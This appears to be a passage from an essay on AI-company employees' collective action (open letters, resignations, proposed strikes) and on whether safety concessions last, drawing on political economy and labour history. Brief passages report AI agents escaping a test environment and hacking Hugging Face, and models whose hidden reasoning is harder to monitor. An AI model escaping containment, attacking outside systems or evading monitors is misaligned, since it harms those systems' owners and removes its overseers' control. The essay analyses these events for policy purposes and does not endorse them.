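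The directors had good reason to believe the threat. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered a job to anyone who left, so the signatories had little to lose by quitting. They could have kept working for Altman with many of the same colleagues. Staying might have cost them more than leaving, because employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Because 97% of the staff had signed, nobody had to worry about leaving alone.

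The directors could also expect the threat to end if they gave in, since employees who wanted Altman back had no reason to leave once he returned. Even so, the directors held out for several days. The signatories complained that directors had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A board that believes this will give little weight to even a very large threat. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the board left.

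This is the clearest success for an employee threat at an AI company, but it did not produce a safety rule. Whether or not the directors had good grounds for dismissing Altman, the employees forced out most of a board whose job was to put safety and the public interest above profit. People who want safety commitments also can't expect the help that Microsoft gave these employees. Microsoft wanted the staff and their products, and it would have had much less reason to help people who were striking to slow those products down. A rival developer might well hire the strikers, but the work they had objected to could then continue there.

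### Military letters and a union at DeepMind

Google's employees tried the methods of 2018 again in early 2026. Nearly 1,000 of them joined more than 100 people from OpenAI in opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Later, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google still signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to put its AI to "any lawful use" in classified work. OpenAI did amend the wording of its own agreement in March, under pressure from customers and lawyers as well as staff.

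About 5% of Google's workforce had signed the Maven letter in 2018, but well under 1% signed either of the new ones. Google had also dismissed 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with Israel, so the remaining employees had reason to expect punishment if they protested. Unlike in 2018, the Pentagon could choose from several other suppliers. Lovely lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies that accepted similar terms, so Google's managers could expect to lose business to competitors if Google refused.

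In May, Google DeepMind's employees in Britain became the first at a frontier developer to vote to unionise. They asked for a commitment not to build technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, close to what Google had promised in 2018. They also wanted an independent ethics body and the right of each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds.

Unlike the letters' signatories, these workers named a penalty. They told *The Guardian* that they were considering protests and "research strikes" if Google refused. In a research strike, staff would stop work likely to significantly improve Gemini or other core products, but continue making minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice.

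A hidden strike, in which employees secretly hold back their best work, protects the people who take part but makes a poor threat. Managers who can't tell a striker from someone having a bad month can't estimate how many people are striking or check that everyone has gone back to normal work after a concession. British unions generally have to ballot their members and notify the employer before a strike, so hidden strikers would probably have no legal protection if their managers found out. A one-day stoppage with a published list of participants would be riskier for employees, but it would show managers much more clearly how many people were taking part.

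Lovely doubts that any of this could stop companies from automating AI research. In his view, employees have a lot of influence over whether their employer signs a particular Pentagon contract, but not over the company's main goal. The Maven case fits that view, because Google gave up a small contract it could do without.

### 1,224 signatures

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers published a joint letter. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms. In the version that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people warned that automated research might speed up AI development until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government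 to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development.

The letter was an appeal to a government that employed none of the signatories, and it mentioned no strike or resignations. It didn't ask their own companies to do anything, or ask anyone to slow down yet. This made it easy to sign for people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is and when a slowdown might become necessary, and easy for employers to support. It could hardly have threatened Amodei, a chief executive who signed it himself, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

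Andrew Trask, whose count Zvi quotes, compared the number of signatories at each company with its headcount on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are much smaller than the 97% of 2023. But many of the signatories held senior research posts, and employees who had worried in private could now see who agreed with them, which is useful to anyone who might later want to organise a strike.

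Anthropic had already taken the July letter's position before endorsing it, so the endorsement is no evidence that its employees had changed the company's position. In June two of its staff, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) noted that the company had loosened its own pledge earlier in the year. It had promised in 2023 to halt dangerous work, but now said it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

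### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 or 8 September (reports differ). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his complaint that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon thought people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

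Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time two of Anthropic's team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed Coxon and kept their jobs. Gary Marcus later cited Hubinger's estimate of the risk when he called for a boycott. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees for a report carried by the Irish Times. One Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. Coxon may have played the role of the first person to act in Granovetter's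 model, whose example leads others to join.

His resignation wasn't a threat, because he attached no condition to it and had already done whatever harm he could by leaving. It was still a costly signal, and his pledge to donate his shares, which Zvi mentioned in *AI #195*, made it costlier. A company can ignore one departure, but it has more reason to worry when colleagues who still work there agree with the person who left.

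On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that companies first let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on a pace, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

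Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan and that Musk had promised nothing specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown. By the end of November, however, the White House had published an accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps on evaluators similar to his own.

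Employees may well have influenced the timing of the essay, which came four or five days after the resignation, though the short gap alone doesn't show that the resignation caused it. An executive has good reason to expect more departures after a tenth of his staff sign a letter, a researcher resigns in public and two team leaders agree with the researcher. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, so he evidently thought they wanted to hear it.

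But no group had told Amodei what it would do if he refused, and nobody called anything off when he published the essay. He said he wrote it because AI was starting to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes around 1,200 AI agents escaping from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacking Hugging Face's systems. An incident on that scale could have changed a chief executive's mind without pressure from staff. It had also alarmed the staff, so it may have caused both their alarm and Amodei's essay. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and may have wanted to look responsible to investors and regulators.

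### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei announced more specific measures on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

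He called these steps voluntary, and Freedom Bunker reports that he said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. The delay also didn't follow from any public demand by employees for six weeks or 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, so it had made the decision well before the essay. Staff who had pressed for a pause since September could have affected that decision, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

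Using its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though its forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They estimate that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

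In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these numbers depend on a model of events that nobody has yet observed, but the reasoning behind them is straightforward.

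Scathing critics included the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the second figure to 85. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two descriptions can both be accurate, since a delay may hurt one company and still hardly slow the whole field. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, although funds also had to buy them because of a change to a stock index.

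### The case for organising

Employees could still make a collective threat, even if the events of 2026 fell short of one. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander urged those who planned to stay at their companies to form organisations that could bargain and strike. They wouldn't need a recognised union, because the US National Labor Relations Act also protects "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over their working conditions. Alexander reads the law as barring companies from firing people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions.

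Many safety demands could count as demands about working conditions. Alexander's examples include protection for whistleblowers, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs. A demand based on the claim that AI might destroy the world probably wouldn't count because, he explains, the legal test is whether something would harm the workplace more than it would harm everything else.

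The protection has other gaps. A company can permanently replace employees who strike over working conditions. The act also leaves out supervisors, so many of the senior researchers whose departure would hurt a company most may have no protection. Alexander isn't very worried about these gaps. Employees can still strike over a purely political demand if they accept that the company may fire them, and he thinks no developer would want to dismiss dozens of nearly irreplaceable people at once and explain it to the press.

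In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and accused them of leaking information about its experiments with looped transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly. These models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Alexander writes that the accusations now seem to be false, and that OpenAI was most likely angry about the leak and wanted to make an example of somebody. If so, the company behaved much like Schelling's robber, who needs to threaten only the first man to move. Researchers may be protected once 50 of them make a threat together, but the few who start collecting names need legal protection more than Alexander suggests.

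His most original proposal is a strike that depends on what happens at another company. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell their researchers to build a looped transformer because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's employees whether they would strike if their own company tried it. If they say yes, OpenAI's managers will find it harder to argue that refusing would only help a rival.

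Some made-up numbers show why this could work. Say that a strike would cost OpenAI $400 million. Giving up the design would cost it $500 million if Anthropic went ahead, but only $100 million if Anthropic held back as well. Managers who are sure that Anthropic will go ahead should put up with the strike. If Anthropic's employees make their promise, and OpenAI's managers see an 80% chance that it will hold Anthropic back, the expected cost of giving up the design is

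0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $500 million = $180 million,

and they should agree to their researchers' demand. In fact any chance above 25% would be enough, so the second group doesn't have to be especially convincing.

The plan fails if a third company is likely to build the design and would affect OpenAI just as much. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build it. If OpenAI's managers think there is an 80% chance that one of them will, the two groups of employees can offer at most a 20% chance that nobody does, and the managers should refuse. Alexander hopes that a deal between two workforces would at least give other companies and governments a standard to copy.

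Employees may also be able to make agreements that their employers can't. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that if competing developers agree to slow down, a court could treat this as restricting output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research cover only part of the problem. Alexander argues that negotiations between unions attract less scrutiny. But he concedes that his looped transformer example may be on the edge of what is legal, especially if it looked like a private arrangement between the two chief executives or had no connection with working conditions. Officially recognised unions get more exemptions from antitrust law, but must stick more closely to workplace matters.

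Alexander thinks such organisations would also be useful where employees already trust their managers. The organisation could set a date by which the company must bring in the evaluators it promised in September, and protest if it didn't. That would make the promise more believable to outsiders, since nobody inside the company can currently enforce it.

### Staying or quitting

Employees who fear what they are building could also quit. In the autumn Alexander published a post called "Against SURA". SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop developing it even if others continue, and that worried employees should quit, regardless of their job or how their employer compares with its rivals.

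Alexander would prefer a pause that everybody joins, including governments, but he thinks it probably won't happen. As a fallback, he wants the companies that take the danger most seriously to stay ahead of the others, agree on a pause among themselves and use the time to make their AI safe. He accepts some risk that they won't agree. The plan depends on those companies being careful, so he doesn't want their most careful people to leave. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compared quitting to deserting from the Ukrainian army. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to stop defending a country that is already at war.

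Zvi replied that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He accepts that a global pause is unlikely and that a careful company might therefore matter a great deal. But he thinks departures from the major developers have clearly helped to raise the alarm, and that a reasonable number of them would probably do good on balance even without a global pause. After Coxon left, for example, members of Congress from both parties called for investigations or new rules, although the hacks had also given them reasons to do so.

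Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a company stops work on new capabilities, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows its example. The company would lose some time but not its staff or its place in the industry. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. Alexander's two-company strike has the same problem, because OpenAI's researchers would need some way to tell what Anthropic was building.

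Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argued that Alexander's fallback plan amounts to saying that we are the good guys and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. Every side in a race can make the same argument. He would rather people followed rules that would make the world better if everyone, including their opponents, followed them. Pace countered the Ukraine comparison with another. If a drug cartel were arming itself to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens did the same to get there first, the government would have little reason to be grateful to the citizens.

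Much of this disagreement is about how hard it will be to make superintelligent AI safe. In an exchange that Zvi quotes, Alexander estimated that a very well-executed version of the fallback plan would have a more than 90% chance of working. If that is right, a careful person who stays at the leading company could do a lot of good. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to 12 months to be enough to find a solution. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which no single company can provide. Someone who agrees with them has much less reason to stay, except to help bring about a wider pause.

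A collective threat also depends on who is left to make it. Suppose that 50 worried researchers work at a company whose managers see a 10% chance that all of them will walk out, an expected loss of five people. If five resign and the rest speak up for them, as Hubinger and Marks did for Coxon, the managers might raise their estimate for the remaining 45 to 30%, an expected loss of another 13 or 14. So the first few departures make the threat stronger. But if all 50 leave one by one, the company can replace them gradually, and nobody is left to make demands.

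Halberstadt advises people who join a developer to announce in advance what would make them leave, and to coordinate their resignations with colleagues if it happens. As in Schelling's account of commitment, publishing a red line makes it embarrassing to ignore later. Researchers could agree, for example, that 40 of them will resign on the day their company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research before the 14 days are up. Managers would know exactly what to avoid, and if they avoided it, the researchers could stay.

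## Whether concessions last after the pressure fades

The 40 researchers in the last example could hold their company to its 14-day wait only while they still worked there and meant to resign together. Most groups that win a concession break up much sooner. Marchers go home, customers get used to another product, and the managers who made the promise can then work out what they would lose by breaking it. This is the commitment problem, and people who foresee it may turn down an offer that looks generous.

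### Why the poor might refuse a good offer

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses the commitment problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote. An elite that feared a revolution could have taxed itself and paid the poor instead. This would have cost it less than democracy, because it could have stopped paying once the danger had passed. But the poor knew the payments could stop, so a promise to pay them might not have been enough to prevent a revolution.

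In the model, a rich elite starts with all the political power, and the poor are the majority. At the start of each period, everyone learns whether a revolution is possible, which it is with probability q. The elite then either gives everyone the vote or keeps power and sets the tax rate. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they do, they take over the economy but destroy part of it in the process. When no revolution is possible, an elite that is still in power pays nothing.

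A simplified example shows how the poor should judge an offer. Suppose each payment is worth 10 to them and a revolution is worth 40. They also have a discount factor of 0.9, which means that they value something one period away at 90% of what it would be worth today. If the elite pays now and promises to keep paying, the poor can rely on today's payment, but after that only on payments in periods when they could revolt again. The promise is worth

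10 + 10q × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 + 90q.

| What the elite offers | Value to the poor | Their best response |
|---|---|---|
| A promise, if they could revolt in 10% of later periods | 19 | Revolt |
| A promise, if they could revolt in 50% of later periods | 55 | Accept |
| A law that always binds | 100 | Accept |

The promise becomes good enough once the poor could revolt in more than a third of later periods. A law that makes the elite pay in every period is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100, however rarely the poor could revolt. In the model, giving the poor the vote has the same effect as this law, because poor voters are the majority and set the tax rate from then on.

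The elite can't settle the matter with a single payment of 40, because the tax rate needed to fund it would drive people to move their work out of the taxed economy. Safety campaigners can't get everything up front either. A company can't test a model in 2026 if it won't train it until 2029, so campaigners have to rely on a promise that it will run the test.

In the model, if the poor are organised well enough to revolt often, the elite can satisfy them with promises and keep its power. If they can revolt only rarely, the elite has to change who makes the decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state while its elite stayed in control, whereas Britain and France extended the vote. German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament, but it couldn't appoint ministers.

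A union that negotiates every year can accept promises that would be almost useless to a movement that can stage mass protests only once, because the union can respond to a broken promise in the next negotiation. The movement should use its protest to ask for a law, a contract or a seat on the decision-making body.

### Objections to the model

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't take the vote back once it has given it. But France, one of their own historical cases, introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. Suppose that in the example there is a 20% chance in each later period that the elite repeals the law for good. The law is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36, and the poor should revolt after all. If the risk is only 10%, the law is worth about 53 and they should accept it.

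The model also assumes that every revolution succeeds, but the Chartist rising of 1839 failed. If a revolution had an even chance of success, and failure did the rebels no harm, it would be worth 20 to them. A promise from the elite would then be enough to prevent a revolution, as long as the poor could revolt in more than a ninth of later periods. Rebels usually suffer a great deal when they fail, so in practice they might accept even less.

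The model treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor wouldn't free ride, because the rebels could refuse to share what they seized with anyone who had stayed at home. Safety campaigns can't withhold what they win from people who didn't take part. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that people might also hold back because they expect others to, but set this problem aside.

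Promises may work somewhat better than the example suggests. In the main version of the model, nobody considers how the others behaved in the past. When Acemoglu and Robinson allowed people to remember broken promises and punish them, the elite could rely on promises in more cases, but not when the threat was rare enough.

The 1832 Reform Act also fits the theory badly, although Acemoglu and Robinson use it as an example. Earl Grey did tell Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But in their model, giving the vote to a minority of the poor does not commit the elite to anything, and the Act left most British people without a vote. They say they could account for gradual reform by adding a middle class to the model. The 1867 Act fits better, since it followed riots in Hyde Park and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from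 about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of that.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on a threat of revolution. Politicians can win over a small electorate with jobs and favours, but as it grows they have to offer things that benefit everybody, such as clean water. Most of the elite could gain from that change, so they might have wanted a larger electorate even without the threat. If so, the reforms lasted because the people who granted them didn't want to withdraw them.

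### Promises to the White House

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 had no penalties and no inspector. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies that signed had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, using only documents the company had published. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

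The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information privately with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got those points automatically because their models produced neither. Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

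A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because some companies would have tested their models and published the results without signing anything. A single set of scores can't show whether companies were doing less than they had a year earlier, but it does show that 17 months after the first signatures, the public often had no way to tell whether a company had kept its word. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count and require companies to publish it.

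### Google's weapons pledge

A precise promise is easier to check, but the company may still withdraw it. On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the promises on weapons and surveillance it had made during the Maven protests of 2018. Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it is much harder to tell whether a company has broken that promise than whether it has started making weapons.

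The model would predict this change. By 2025 the pledge cost Google more, because the Pentagon was buying more AI and rivals were eager to sell it. Breaking the pledge was also safer, because the 2024 dismissals had made another revolt like the one in 2018 less likely. Employees' contracts didn't mention the pledge, so they couldn't sue when Google dropped it.

The pledge lasted more than six and a half years and helped keep Google out of the bidding for a large Pentagon contract. A promise that a company can rewrite may therefore be worth winning, especially if the danger it addresses is likely to come soon.

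### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Its history shows that a company may revise a promise that nobody else can enforce, but not what happens to a promise after a threat has gone, because no campaign had forced Anthropic to adopt the policy.

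Anthropic (2026) lists most of the changes on its website, including some that followed its lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit, and the new version of the policy extended the limit to six months. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that rushing tests made them worse and that few employees would be capable of the theft. These may be good reasons, but a rule does little to restrain a company that can relax it just after failing to meet it or just before it applies.

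The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

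Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that all competitors that will soon match it have made a good case that their models are safe. Both promises are conditional, like the one that marchers in San Francisco demanded, but they depend on what rivals are doing in private. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

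Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, whose criticisms Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving a personal view of the update, replies in effect that the commitment was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

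The difference between the old promise and the new one mattered in November 2026. The policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress and automation is a likely cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noticed that the company said in an amended share prospectus filed on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. He found no separate announcement.

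Under the current policy, Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it meets the threshold. It plans to log all its critical development work, look for signs of sabotage by people or AI systems, and do more ambitious research on security. The prospectus said the company was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of new models. Anthropic delayed training its next model that month, but Amodei called the delay voluntary.

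Outsiders can at least check more of what Anthropic says than they could in 2023, because the policy now requires regular risk reports and provides for outside experts to review them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress was 1.97 times the baseline, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Most of the researchers involved at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it.

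Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, has been able to ask for such a review and approve the reviewers. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, and no outsider can veto the change. Anthropic also grades its own progress towards its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early, after judging that its automated search for ways around its safeguards did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them.

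California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a document separate from its main safety policy. Calvin calls that document weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. The law therefore does less than it could to hold Anthropic to the promises in its main policy.

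### How institutions resist

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied what happened to a wider range of demands. They found 87 possible cases in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and news reports. They kept those in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable company or public body, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing different. This left 43 cases, ranging from lawsuits over welfare cuts to protests against data centres. The method is suited to studying how disputes unfold, but it favours well-known disputes, so it can't show how often people win.

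The institutions resisted in six ways:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was answerable for its own actions.
- They denied the harm or played it down, as New York's police did when they said they had no institutional relationship with the facial recognition company Clearview AI.
- They tried to stop people from challenging them at all. Clearview argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a company based in New York, but a court disagreed.
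- They defended the system. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an algorithm that graded school-leavers in 2020 "robust".
- They kept it secret. Idaho claimed that the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- They made small concessions or delayed large ones. Amazon appealed against a fine and carried on with the disputed practice in the meantime.

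In Idaho, people whose budgets the state had cut argued that it had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 that required a new system, but the state still hadn't fully introduced it by 2026. Arkansas repaid some of the people whose care it had cut, but resisted an audit of the algorithm. In both states, the institution that had lost the argument still ran the programme, so it could decide how quickly and how much to change.

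The British government dropped its grading algorithm within days of the protests. The harm was obvious, it was clear who had caused it, and ministers could easily use teachers' grades instead. Pi and colleagues found the same three conditions in the other disputes that ended within a year. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training had none of these advantages, since the harm lay mostly in the future and the demand threatened the industry's main business.

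Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat the period after a victory as a separate stage, with its own plan for monitoring and pressure. In the example with the elite and the poor, such a plan raises q, the chance that the threat comes back. The plan also costs money at a time when most supporters think they have won.

### The Nimbus clause

A promise to a third party can also prevent a target from conceding. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government for about $1.2 billion. Employees of both companies objected. When a reporter asked whether a boycott might make the companies shut down the service, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said that the terms of the tender ruled this out. Pi and colleagues likewise report that the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, and contrast this with Project Maven,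 where employees succeeded.

Schelling described how people who make threats bind themselves so that they can't back down. Here the customer got the target to bind itself first. Giving in to employees over Maven meant letting a small contract run out, but giving in over Nimbus would mean breaking a large one and probably paying damages. The clause raises C, the loss from conceding in the first section's decision rule, so the protesters would have to threaten much more harm to outweigh it.

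The clause probably wasn't the only reason the protests failed. Google wanted the business, and it had shown in 2024 that it would fire people over it. The contract is also not public, so outsiders know its terms only from officials and press reports. Still, AI companies sell to many governments and large firms, and any of them could ask for a similar clause. Campaigners who oppose a particular use of a developer's models would do better to object before the developer signs a contract.

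### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing workers and campaigners used the same tool to make a concession last. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. For years, Western clothing brands had paid private auditors to check their suppliers, and auditors had visited factories in the building. Within three weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands, including H&M and the owner of Zara, had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations.

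The unions had already offered brands a similar agreement in 2012, which would take effect once four companies signed, but only two did. After the collapse, consumers' anger and a petition with about a million signatures made it much harder for brands to refuse. Because the organisers already had a text, they could use a few weeks of intense pressure to get an agreement that would last for five years.

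More than 200 companies eventually signed. The agreement covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers, and it worked as follows:

- Independent engineers inspected every factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers and published what they found.
- The brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each, and had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs.
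- If a factory refused to make the repairs, every brand had to stop buying from it.
- Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the committee in charge. If the committee couldn't settle a dispute, either side could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result.

The unions used the last of these powers in 2016, when they took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, claiming that the brands hadn't made their suppliers fix dangers in time or helped to pay for the work. The arbitrators ruled that they could hear the cases, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The cases took place three to five years after the disaster, when few shoppers were still thinking about it.

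By 2018, according to the Accord's own figures, factories had fixed about 85% of the dangers that engineers found in the first inspections. That is impressive, since the repairs included new fire doors, sprinklers and sometimes stronger columns. But arbitration may not fully explain it. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies disliked the legal liability and set up a rival scheme, which gave unions no comparable right to take them to arbitration. That scheme reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rival scheme covered fewer than half as many factories and both schemes reported on themselves. Both schemes also employed engineers, published their results and required members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and these shared features may explain most of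 the progress.

The Accord also depended on a government that hadn't signed it. After a factory owner sued, Bangladesh's courts threatened to shut down the Accord's operations there, and in 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to a new council on which factory owners also have seats. The brands and unions have renewed their agreement several times, most recently in 2023, and extended it to Pakistan. The unions had to negotiate each renewal with less public anger behind them than in 2013, but the brands kept the arbitration clause. By then the brands had paid for inspections for years, and leaving would have attracted attention.

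### Which concessions hold

| Concession | Who can change it | Who checks it | What it costs to break it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
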